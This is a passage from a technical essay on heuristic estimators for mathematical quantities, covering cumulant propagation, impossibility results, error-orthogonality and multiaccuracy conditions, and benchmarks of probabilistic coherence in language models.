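Each "or" gate outputs 1 with probability 3/4 and the "xor" gate with probability 1/2, so the estimate for each of L and R is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The estimate for the output is 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64. But only two of the eight possible inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), make the output 1, so the true probability is 2/8.

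All the estimates before the last gate are exact. The error comes from treating L and R as independent even though both use z₁ xor z₃. The probability that both are 1 is 2/8, but independence would give 9/64. An argument that includes this correlation corrects the estimate to 3/8 + 3/8 − 2 × 2/8 = 2/8.

### Cumulant propagation

A better estimator therefore needs to track relationships between intermediate values. The best attempt in the 2022 paper, cumulant propagation, does this for circuits that add and multiply real numbers. It estimates a circuit's average output when the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

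The crudest version tracks only the average of each intermediate value. It adds averages at an addition gate, which is always correct, and multiplies them at a multiplication gate, which is correct only if the two values are uncorrelated. If the circuit multiplies an input z by itself, this version gives 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average of z² is 1. The next version also tracks covariances, and gets this case right because

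E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).

To find how XY varies with a third value Z, the program needs one more quantity:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term, κ(X, Y, Z), is a joint cumulant, the part of E[XYZ] that averages and covariances don't account for. For example, if X and Y are random bits and Z is X xor Y, then every pair is independent, but κ(X, Y, Z) = −1/8. Averages and covariances are also cumulants, for one and two values, and there are others for four or more. A joint cumulant is zero whenever some of its values are independent of the rest, so setting unknown cumulants to zero extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups.

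In this system, an argument is a list of groups of values whose cumulants the program should track. The program sets all other cumulants to zero. Combining arguments means merging their lists, so repeating or reordering them makes no difference.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu report that cumulant propagation has all six properties except respect for proofs. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and suppose no argument mentions the covariance of X and Z. The program sets it to zero, and its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is

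1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 = −1.2.

Cumulant propagation has no way to use the one-line proof that a square can't be negative. The mistake is setting the covariance of X and Z to zero. If both follow Y this closely, their covariance must be at least 0.62.

The same mistake can produce a negative probability. Let X, Y and Z now be bits in a circuit, each equal to 1 half the time. Suppose the arguments show that X and Y differ 5 percent of the time, and so do Y and Z. The program treats X and Z as independent, so it estimates that they differ 50 percent of the time. When X and Z differ, Y differs from exactly one of them. When they agree, Y differs from both or neither. The two 5 percents must therefore add up to the 50 percent plus twice the probability that Y differs from both, which makes that probability −20 percent. An estimator that traded at this price would pay someone 20 cents to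 take a ticket that pays $1 if Y differs from both and nothing otherwise.

Clipping the output, which replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, breaks linearity. Y differs from X either when it differs from both X and Z, estimated at −20 percent, or when it differs from X alone, estimated at 25 percent. These add up to 5 percent, which matches the estimate for Y differing from X. Clipping changes the −20 percent to 0, so the parts add up to 25 percent while the estimate for the whole is still 5 percent. Clipping also throws away the information behind the estimate, and in effect assumes that the uncalculated terms exactly cancel the calculated ones.

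It would be better to change the guess about X and Z. One way is to choose the maximum entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution that fits the known facts. In this example, X and Z then differ 9.5 percent of the time, and Y differs from both 0.25 percent of the time. For covariances, this repair adds only a moderate amount of computing time. For higher cumulants, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown, and sometimes no maximum entropy distribution exists.

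### What is possible, and what is ruled out

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote in 2022 that they were "not aware of any estimator" with all six properties. Nobody could prove that no such estimator exists for the six properties as they stand, because two of them have no precise definition. Proofs can only cover the formal properties, or particular ways of making the informal ones precise.

Neyman's thesis contains one positive and one negative result of this kind, both from joint work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They concern boolean circuits with random inputs. Here, an estimator is linear if its estimate for a circuit is the average of its estimates for the two circuits made by fixing one of the input bits at 0 or at 1. It respects proofs if its estimates obey every linear inequality between circuits' probabilities that the arguments prove.

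The positive result is an algorithm that satisfies both properties in time polynomial in the length of its input:

1. Collect all the linear inequalities that the arguments prove.
2. Add the equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed.
3. Find any set of numbers that satisfies all of these constraints.
4. Use those numbers to build a simple linear model of how the circuit in question behaves on each input, and return the model's average.

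Weighing heuristic arguments can work well if the arguments are suitable. Neyman considers formulas that join several clauses with "and", where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". A random clause is true 7/8 of the time, so a formula with five clauses is true on average (7/8)⁵, or about 51 percent, of the time. For each variable, a further argument accounts for where the formula negates it. With these arguments, the algorithm gives the same estimate as a linear regression that explained 78 percent of the variance among ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses.

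But the two properties are weak. With no arguments, the algorithm returns 0 for every circuit. If the arguments prove only that two circuits each output 1 half the time, it still returns 0 for the circuit that joins them with "and", where the presumption of independence would give 1/4. Neyman also considers a less arbitrary version, which takes the centre of the region that the constraints allow. For three circuits about which nothing is known, this gives a sensible 1/2 each. But if we add the circuit that joins all three with "and", along with the inequalities that its probability must satisfy whatever the three circuits are, each of the original estimates moves from 1/2 to 14/25. Since these inequalities give no information about the original circuits, this violates any reasonable version of independence of irrelevant arguments.

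| Estimator | Linear | Respects proofs | Presumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of proven bounds | no | yes | no |
| Cumulant propagation | yes | no | yes |
| Neyman's algorithm for circuits | yes | yes | no |

Boundedness requires every probability estimate to lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy linearity, respect for proofs and boundedness together unless P = PP. PP is a class of problems related to counting solutions, and it contains all of NP, so P = PP would imply P = NP.

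The proof shows that the three properties would force the estimator to count solutions exactly. For example, suppose a circuit takes six input bits, x₁, x₂, x₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃, and outputs 0 if each x differs from the matching b, and 1 otherwise. Of the 64 inputs, 8 give 0, so the probability of 1 is 7/8. Suppose the estimator is given a proof of this and eight short proofs, one for each input that gives 0. By linearity, its estimates for the 64 individual inputs must add up to 64 × 7/8 = 56. Respect for proofs makes eight of them 0. The other 56 can't exceed 1, so each must be exactly 1, which means the estimator has the right answer for every input.

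The same argument works for circuits with many clauses. Each short proof then shows that the circuit outputs 0 on a huge number of inputs at once. The estimates for those inputs must average 0, and since none can be negative, all are 0. As before, every other estimate must be 1. Fixing the b bits gives a particular formula, and by linearity the estimate for that formula must be exactly the fraction of inputs that make it true. No known method can calculate this fraction in general for a formula with a few hundred variables.

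This theorem doesn't rule out the six properties, because boundedness isn't one of them. Respect for proofs only requires an estimate to lie between 0 and 1 once the estimator has a proof of those bounds for that particular circuit. Anyone interested in a few circuits can supply those proofs, and Neyman's algorithm will then keep its estimates within the bounds. The theorem applies only if every estimate must be bounded without such a proof, including the estimates for exponentially many individual inputs that nobody asked about. The 2022 paper initially defines a heuristic estimator for statements as a program whose output lies between 0 and 1, which now looks too demanding for circuits.

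An estimate outside these limits can be as accurate as one inside them. Neyman points out that if the true probability is 0.1, an estimate of −0.2 is as close as an estimate of 0.4. Insisting on sensible-looking values could therefore do more harm than good when the goal is to minimise squared error over many circuits. Someone who needs a probability for a single claim can at least tell from −0.2 that the arguments so far have missed something, which clipping the estimate would hide.

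Neyman doubts that researchers have found the right list of properties. In October 2024, ARC still described the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm and proposed a further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors.

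## Can an estimator be required not to predict its own errors?

Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They call this the principle of unpredictable errors. An estimator that can tell which way its estimate is wrong should already have corrected it. Bayesian reasoners automatically obey a version of this principle. If they expect tomorrow's evidence to raise an estimate, they should raise it today, so their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. This is the martingale property.

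In the earlier example, the initial estimate for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 was 90. The first proof could move it to between 85.5 (if the digit is 0) and 94.5 (if it is 9), and the ten possible new estimates average 90. The drop from 90 to 78 over all twenty proofs isn't a fault in the estimator, because a sum of twenty random digits has a standard deviation of about 13 and nobody could have known in advance that this one would be low.

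### Estimating one's own estimates

Iterated estimation turns the martingale property into a rule for heuristic estimators. If the set Π contains every argument in Π′, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner G(Y | Π) is the number the estimator would output if it had all the arguments in Π. That number is a mathematical quantity, the output of a program on a particular input, so we can ask the estimator to estimate it. Suppose the estimator has only the proof about √101, and we ask it to estimate what it would output if it also had the proof about √102. The true answer is 90, but the rule requires 90.5, its present estimate of Y, because it should use only the arguments it has. The rule forbids the estimator from estimating Y at 90.5 while also estimating that further proofs will lower that estimate to 88. Logical inductors obey a similar rule about their own future prices, but only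 in the long run.

Error orthogonality is more demanding. If Π contains every argument in Π₁ and Π₂, then for any quantities X and Y,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

This condition multiplies the error in the estimate of Y by an estimate of X and requires the estimator to estimate the product as zero. If it estimated the product as positive, it would in effect predict that Y exceeds its estimate when the estimate of X is high. Adding a small multiple of the estimate of X would then improve the estimate of Y.

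An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation in the digit example and still break this rule. Suppose that after the proof about √101 it moved its estimate twice as far as it should, to 90 + 2 × (d − 4.5) for a digit d. The ten possible estimates would still average 90. But they would be too high for large digits and too low for small ones, and the average product of the error and the digit would be −8.25 instead of 0.

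The condition on the sets of arguments allows errors that are predictable only in hindsight. If the estimator estimates 90 with no arguments, its error correlates with the first digit, and the average product of the error and the digit is +8.25. This is allowed because the estimator didn't have the proof of that digit when it made the estimate.

In ordinary probability theory, both rules are theorems about conditional averages. A heuristic estimator doesn't average over possible worlds, so its designer has to impose the rules, and Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with this. The first is that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by checking whether an expression has the form G(Y | Π) and, if so, ignoring the extra arguments in Π and returning its current estimate of Y. This trick would work equally well if the estimator's estimates were terrible. The researchers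 want an estimator that satisfies the rule because of how it treats expressions in general. Nobody knows whether also requiring linearity and respect for proofs would rule out the trick.

The other difficulty is that the rules are hard to use when designing an estimator. A designer needs properties that determine the estimator's output on simple inputs, as linearity determines the estimate of 2X from the estimate of X. But even the simplest equation that follows from either rule contains the estimator's own source code, which the designer hasn't written yet.

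### Errors that average out

To avoid nested estimates, Christiano and colleagues also try replacing the estimator's view of its errors with their actual average over many problems. Let D be a probability distribution over problems, Y the true answer to a problem drawn from D, and f(Y) the estimate. A predictor X is any number one can compute for each problem. The estimator is X-accurate over D if

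E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. With X = 1, this requires only that the errors average zero. With X = f(Y), it requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the estimates themselves, which is called self-accuracy. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is accurate for each of them.

Linear regression can make an estimator X-accurate. Draw a whole number from 10 to 29 at random, and let Y be 1 if it is prime and 0 if not. Six of the twenty numbers are prime, so estimating 0.3 for every number gives errors that average zero. Now let X be +1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones. All six primes are odd, so the errors add up to 6 − 10 × 0.3 = 3 over the odd numbers and to −3 over the even ones. The average of error times X is (3 + 3)/20 = 0.3, which means the estimator isn't X-accurate. Regression corrects this by adding cX to each estimate, where

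c = E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] / E[X²] = 0.3/1 = 0.3.

The new estimates are 0.6 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The errors now add up to zero within each group, so they are uncorrelated with X, and the mean squared error has dropped from 0.21 to 0.12. In general, an estimator is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X can't reduce its mean squared error.

An X-accurate estimator's errors can still be predictable from patterns that X doesn't capture. For example, 15, 21 and 27 each get 0.6, although checking for divisibility by 3 shows that they aren't prime.

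Each accuracy condition is also weak by itself. Suppose the problems have the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Estimate | 1-accurate | c₁-accurate | Self-accurate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | yes | 13 |
| 3c₂ | yes | no | yes | 4 |
| 2c₁ | yes | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 6c₂ | yes | yes | no | 9 |
| 2c₁ + 3c₂ | yes | yes | yes | 0 |

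An estimator that always answers 0 is useless, but it is both 1-accurate and self-accurate. The estimate 2c₁ + 6c₂ is c₁-accurate but fails the test for self-accuracy because it varies too widely. Multiplying it by 0.55 would improve it.

For a heuristic estimator, an argument is a short program that computes a predictor X for each problem. An estimator given this argument should be X-accurate, whatever other arguments it receives. The condition therefore tests how well an estimator merges arguments. Regression satisfies it in principle, but requires knowing how strongly the predictors overlap.

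### Products of normal variables

The first of two case studies concerns the average value of the product Z₁ × Z₂ × ... × Zₙ, where the variables are jointly normal with mean 0 and known covariances. It captures the main difficulty in estimating the average output of a circuit that adds and multiplies. Isserlis found an exact formula in 1918. Split the variables into pairs, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up the results over every possible way of pairing. For four variables, the answer is

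Cov₁₂Cov₃₄ + Cov₁₃Cov₂₄ + Cov₁₄Cov₂₃.

One hundred variables have about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ pairings. Computing the whole sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

Some partial sums are easy to compute, though. One such sum includes only the pairings that match variables 1 to 4 among themselves, 5 to 8 among themselves, and so on. With 100 variables, it covers 3²⁵ pairings, about 850 billion, but it is just the product of 25 brackets with three terms each. In this case study, each heuristic argument computes a partial sum of this kind.

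Christiano and colleagues draw each covariance independently from a standard normal distribution. Each term in the sum then has mean 0 and variance 1, and different terms are uncorrelated. A partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate by itself, because the terms it leaves out are uncorrelated with the ones it includes.

Merging two partial sums is harder. Let A, B and C be the three terms for four variables, and suppose one argument computes A + B and another computes A + C. Adding these sums would count A twice. Regression gives each sum a weight of 2/3, so the estimate of A + B + C is 4A/3 + 2B/3 + 2C/3 and the error is −A/3 + B/3 + C/3. The average product of this error with A + B is −1/3 + 1/3 = 0, and the same holds for A + C. The mean squared error is 1/3, compared with 1 for either argument alone.

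The right weights depend on how many terms the partial sums share. If two partial sums have s terms each and share k of them, both weights are s/(s + k). Christiano and colleagues prove that finding k is #P-hard by building two partial sums from a logical formula that joins three-variable clauses with "and". One sum has a term for every way of setting the formula's variables to true or false. The other has a term for every way of choosing, separately for each clause, one of the seven settings of its variables that make it true. A term belongs to both sums exactly when the settings chosen for all the clauses are consistent with each other and so give a solution of the whole formula. Therefore, k is the number of solutions.

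So computing an accurate linear merge (a weighted sum of the two arguments) is #P-hard. The theorem doesn't rule out a more complicated merge that is both accurate and efficient, but the authors conjecture that none exists.

Approximating k is easier, because one can draw random terms from one sum and count how many belong to the other. Running the regression with these approximate overlaps gives an approximately accurate estimator. With probability at least 1 − δ, it satisfies

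(E[(Y − f) × X])² ≤ ε² × E[X²] × E[f²]

when X is any of the partial sums, the constant 1 or the estimate f itself. This means that the best correction using a multiple of X would be at most ε times the typical size of the estimate.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the arguments don't overlap too strongly. Its running time depends on the smallest singular value σ of the correlation matrix of the partial sums, which is close to 0 when one sum is nearly a linear combination of the others. For two sums with correlation r, σ is 1 − r. The bound on the number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, so raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 10,000. If two exponentially large sums differ in a single term, σ is exponentially small.

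Christiano and colleagues believe that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would remove the dependence on σ but might sacrifice self-accuracy. They are unwilling to give up self-accuracy because a very noisy estimator has a large E[f²], which could let it satisfy the inequality for every partial sum, but it would still fail the test with X = f.

### The permanent of a matrix

The second case study estimates the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. Computing the permanent is #P-hard.

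Different presumptions of independence give three simple estimates. The row estimate R takes one entry from each row but ignores the rule about columns. The column estimate C takes one entry from each column but ignores the rule about rows. The matrix estimate M ignores both rules. For a two-by-two matrix, they are

- R = (a + b)(c + d)/2
- C = (a + c)(b + d)/2
- M = (a + b + c + d)²/8.

If the entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, regression combines these into R + C − M + 1/2. This estimate is accurate with respect to constants, R, C, M and itself. Its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for R or C alone. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 10 and the regression estimate is 10.5.

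For the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), however, the permanent is 0 and the regression estimate is −1.5. A matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent, so the estimator doesn't respect a one-line proof. Regression can fail this way for larger matrices too.

The example with primes shows where the negative values come from. If we add divisibility by 3 to the regression, the numbers 12, 18 and 24 get a probability of −0.3 of being prime. The regression subtracts 0.3 from the average of 0.3 because they are even, and another 0.3 because they are multiples of 3. Multiplying corrections works better here. Being odd doubles the probability, and not being a multiple of 3 multiplies it by 10/7, so a number with both properties gets 0.3 × 2 × 10/7 = 6/7, which is correct because six of the seven such numbers are prime.

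For the permanent, the analogous merge is R × C / M, which is M multiplied by R/M to account for the row rule and by C/M to account for the column rule. It gives 10.08 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and 0 for the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). It is never negative for a matrix without negative entries.

Christiano and colleagues find this merge natural and well motivated, but it isn't accurate. Over the 15 two-by-two matrices of zeros and ones that contain at least one 1, its estimates average 0.44, while the permanents average 0.53. It also breaks down when a matrix has negative entries and all its entries sum to zero, because M is then zero. Refining M so that it never picks the same entry twice brings the merge closer to self-accuracy, but not all the way. One might get both accuracy and nonnegative estimates by returning a fixed constant for every matrix without negative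 entries and using a suitable regression for the rest. But this would use none of the three arguments for the matrices where the multiplicative merge works well.

The authors conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality, mainly because the choice of D seems arbitrary. They want an estimate to depend only on the arguments, not on which other problems one might have drawn from D. They still think some formal version of the principle should hold, but they have none to propose.

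The negative estimates of the permanent seem to me a weaker objection than the arbitrary distribution. Regression has the smallest average squared error of any linear merge, even with a few impossible values. But a low average error is of little use to someone who wants an estimate for one particular matrix.

### Tests with limited computing power

A distribution over problems is less of an obstacle if the aim is to do as well as possible on average. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) begins with a bet on whether 7614829, the number on a licence plate, is prime. Using the prime number theorem and checking for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 gives a probability of about 22 percent, though the number is composite (271 × 28099). In the paper's theory, a probability is good if it comes from a fast algorithm and no other fast algorithm does better on average over similar problems.

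More precisely, they take a distribution over problems for each size k. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in polynomial time and no other polynomial-time algorithm has a smaller mean squared error, except by an amount that vanishes as k grows. This is nearly equivalent to a condition on errors. For every polynomial-time test S with bounded values,

E[(P − Y) × S] → 0 as k grows,

where S may depend on both the problem and the estimate. One can think of S as an opponent who sees each estimate and tries to guess whether it is too high or too low.

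The two conditions are related because, as in regression, subtracting the predictable part of the error improves the estimate. If S stays between −1 and 1 and the average product is e, then subtracting e × S from the estimate lowers the mean squared error by at least e². So if no fast algorithm can improve on the estimator by more than 0.0001, the average product can be at most 0.01.

Optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Adding the estimates for two quantities gives an estimate for their sum, at least when the estimators meet the condition on errors. Optimal estimators are also calibrated over any range of probabilities that they use often enough. In some cryptographic problems the optimal estimate is 1/2, for example when no efficient program can guess a hidden bit better than chance.

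Such an estimator exists for every problem if someone supplies a short hint for each input size, but the hints may be impossible to compute. Kosoy and Appel prove that one also exists without hints when a program can generate random problems together with answers that are right on average. For example, a program can multiply two random primes to produce a number along with its factors. Much like machine learning, the estimator tries every short program on the generated examples and uses the one with the smallest squared error. For some other problems, no such estimator exists without hints.

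Kosoy and Appel also partly answer the objection that the distribution is arbitrary. Given enough hints, an optimal estimator stays optimal when a polynomial-time program changes how often each problem comes up, although the permitted error grows. Restricting the distribution to 1 percent of the problems can multiply that error by 100. The guarantee therefore covers any large group of problems that a fast program can recognise, but not a single chosen problem. Kosoy and Appel think it is much less clear that a single claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability.

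The term "multiaccuracy" comes from research on fairness in algorithms. One motivation was a study of commercial face recognition systems that identified gender with roughly 90 percent accuracy overall, but with differences of as much as 34 percent between dark-skinned women and light-skinned men. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, require that

E[c(x) × (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

for every test c in a chosen class, where f(x) is the prediction for a person x, y(x) is the truth and α is a small tolerance. A test might equal 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Ideally, the class would contain every possible test, but the predictor would then have to get every answer right, which nobody can learn from a small sample. This is logical omniscience again in a different setting, and Kim and colleagues avoid it by using only tests that a learning algorithm can find.

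Their method trains a simple model, the auditor, on examples with known answers to predict the errors. If the auditor succeeds, the method uses the predicted errors to correct the predictor's outputs, then repeats the audit with new examples. It stops when the auditor can no longer find a pattern in the errors. The auditor needs nothing from the predictor except its outputs, so one could apply the same procedure to a learned estimator of mathematical claims, using settled claims as the examples.

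An estimator that passes such an audit may still correlate less with the truth than the best test in the class does. If that test has a correlation of a with the truth, a multiaccurate predictor has a correlation of at least 2a − 1, according to *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025). This minimum is 0.6 when a is 0.8, but the guarantee disappears once a falls to 0.5, because the predictor can still make errors that no test in the class detects.

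Also requiring calibration rules out many predictable errors that self-accuracy allows. Self-accuracy requires the errors to be uncorrelated with the estimates, whereas calibration requires them to average zero at each value of the estimate, which makes them uncorrelated with every function of the estimates.

### From coherence to average accuracy

The principle becomes testable if we average the estimator's errors over claims with known answers, instead of relying on its own estimate of those errors. Anyone with a set of settled claims can look for a predictor that correlates with the errors and, if they find one, use regression to correct the estimates. Special treatment of expressions that mention the estimator no longer helps, because the test doesn't involve any.

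The drawback is that an estimator can be accurate on average and still give contradictory estimates for individual claims. In the earlier example of the whole numbers from 10 to 29, an estimator could give "n is prime" a probability of 0.6 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, but give "n is not prime" 0.7 for every number. The errors in each set of estimates average zero, yet the two probabilities add up to 1.3 for an odd number and 0.7 for an even one.

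A well-chosen predictor can detect this. Let s be the amount by which the estimates for a claim and its negation together exceed 1. The two errors then add up to −s. If both sets of estimates are s-accurate, the average of s² is zero, so the probabilities add up to 1 for every claim that D can produce. In the example, s is 0.3 for odd numbers and −0.3 for even ones. Correcting the estimates for "n is not prime" by regression on s changes them to 0.4 and 1, which makes the pairs coherent. So an auditor can recover some coherence from average accuracy by including violations of coherence among the predictors.

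Choosing different predictors can't make up for a lack of known answers, because errors on open claims may follow a different pattern from errors on settled ones. Someone who chooses the questions can also target the estimator's mistakes, for instance by asking only about 15, 21 and 27.

*Competing with sampling* describes the Alignment Research Center's shift in 2025 towards the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what neural networks output. The talk *Low probability estimation* explains the conjecture behind this goal, called the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well.

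The Alignment Research Center also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products, a family of problems close to the first case study. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that a method without sampling can be substantially more efficient than sampling for wide, simple neural networks with random weights, before any training.

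## Do language models' probabilities agree with one another?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven recent language models related questions and compared the answers, to see how far the models already have a kind of coherence that the research organisation LawZero wants to train into a predictor. The test uses the law of total probability. If exactly one of several possibilities z holds, then

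P(X) = the sum, over all z, of P(z) × P(X given z).

The law follows from the axioms, and people rely on it whenever they split a question into cases.

### Splitting a question into cases

One of Potash's items asks whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Three news sources have reported on the plant, and the model sees their track records. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, is either careful or careless, and the model has to infer which. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability is

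0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose a model gets all the parts right but answers 0.35 when asked directly about the plant. The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the answer calculated from the parts, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here it is −0.62 − (−0.81), or about 0.2. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

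Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Some gave every number the calculation needed, while others used words such as "usually". The hardest were about claims that join several facts. Brackets in the table show 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
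| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

For the two most coherent models, the direct answer differed from the assembled one by less than two percentage points on average. Their lead over Gemini, GLM and Haiku is statistically clear, but the difference between the two is not.

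The last column counts the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The two models that reasoned least were the most coherent, but they differ from the others in developer and training. Potash therefore also compared different wordings of the same question put to the same model. The amount of reasoning a wording drew out had almost no correlation with the size of the residuals (−0.08 to +0.13).

### Unstable answers and conflicting ones

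A residual can arise because a model's answers shift with the wording, or because its judgments conflict however one asks. To separate the two, Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that...". Let σ be the typical variation of the residual between wordings. Averaging over three wordings still leaves noise of about σ/√3, so the persistent residual comes from subtracting it:

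persistent² = average of (mean residual over the three wordings)² − σ²/3.

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual but appear to differ in how much of it comes from noise. If GLM's underlying judgments were coherent, its noise of 0.53 would still produce three-wording averages of about 0.31. The observed averages are about 0.33, which leaves little persistent disagreement. Gemini's noise would produce averages of about 0.29, but the observed averages are about 0.40. Averaging several answers should therefore remove most of GLM's incoherence but leave most of Gemini's. However, the two intervals overlap because they rest on only 83 cases.

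The persistent part varies from item to item. DeepSeek is almost exactly coherent on most items (its median residual is 0.013) and consistently wrong on a few. A fixed correction, such as lowering every direct answer slightly, would therefore help little.

### Negations, exclusive labels and added evidence

Simpler rules are easier to test one at a time. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) examined Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Each of their 160 items has three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. For example, a passage may support a statement, contradict it or do neither. They asked Jev separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't.

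The sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Variation between answers to identical questions could explain only 0.013 of this. The error was larger for three labels, whose probabilities added up to 1.14. Exactly one label applies, so the probabilities should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.38. This excess enters the sum once for a negation pair and three times for three labels, which is why a model can do well on negations and worse on longer lists.

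Pulling every estimate towards 0.5 would produce much the same pattern. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) discusses the Bayesian Sampler, an account of human judgment in which people combine a few mental samples with a prior each time they judge a probability. With a symmetric prior, estimates of 1/3 rise and estimates of 2/3 fall by the same amount, so the estimates for a claim and its negation still add up to 1, but those for three alternatives add up to more. This fits Jev's answers about single labels (0.047 too high) and about "either of the other two labels" (0.043 too low). It doesn't fit the answers to questions containing "not", which were about right on average.

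A language model's coherence score depends on the method used to obtain its probabilities. Li and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, using the same questions. When they asked it to write down a number, the average negation error was 0.122. When they used the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word, the error was 0.293. For the label "entailment", this second method gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and only 0.42 that it didn't. In 196 of 480 pairs, it favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

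Jev's negation error also depended on its confidence, falling from 0.142 when its estimate was within 0.2 of one half to 0.018 when the estimate was at least 0.4 away. The negation error of Qwen's next-word probabilities did not fall with confidence.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for errors with a consistent direction. They described everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked models separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. For fourteen of the sixteen models, the two probabilities added up to between 4 and 17 points more than 100 percent on average. The sums for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 5 and 8 points below 100 percent. When the description stated the probability, all the models repeated it and the errors disappeared.

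Two more tests covered five of these models. The models rarely broke the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A, with error rates between 0 and 10 percent. In the other test, Cho and Koshiyama added evidence step by step and checked whether the probability moved in the direction the evidence supported. In English, 28 to 33 percent of the comparisons went the wrong way, and the range was 26 to 47 percent for three models tested in ten languages.

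These failures are less clear-cut than violations of the conjunction rule. No axiom determines whether a particular sentence should raise or lower a probability, so the test relies on its designers' judgment. But error rates near 30 percent are hard to explain by ambiguous sentences alone. Similar failures on mathematical claims would be serious, for example if an estimator became less confident in a conjecture, without good reason, after verifying more cases.

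### How much could a bookmaker win?

Error rates for different coherence rules are hard to combine, because missing a negation by 0.1 and breaking a conjunction rule by 0.1 may not be equally bad. Both can be measured on one scale by calculating the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) built on earlier tests by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, in which GPT-4 was inconsistent even on negations.

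In Paleka and colleagues' version, a bettor may change any of the forecaster's prices. Moving the price of a claim from p to q earns the bettor ln q − ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, and the bettor moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the claim is true, the bettor loses 0.107 on it and gains 0.117 on the negation. If it is false, the bettor gains 0.096 on it and loses 0.086 on the negation. Either way, the profit is about 0.01. If the forecaster's prices were 0.89 and 0.01, their sum would also differ from 1 by 0.1, but the bettor's profit would be about 0.057, because the same error gives the bettor more when a price is close to 0 or 1.

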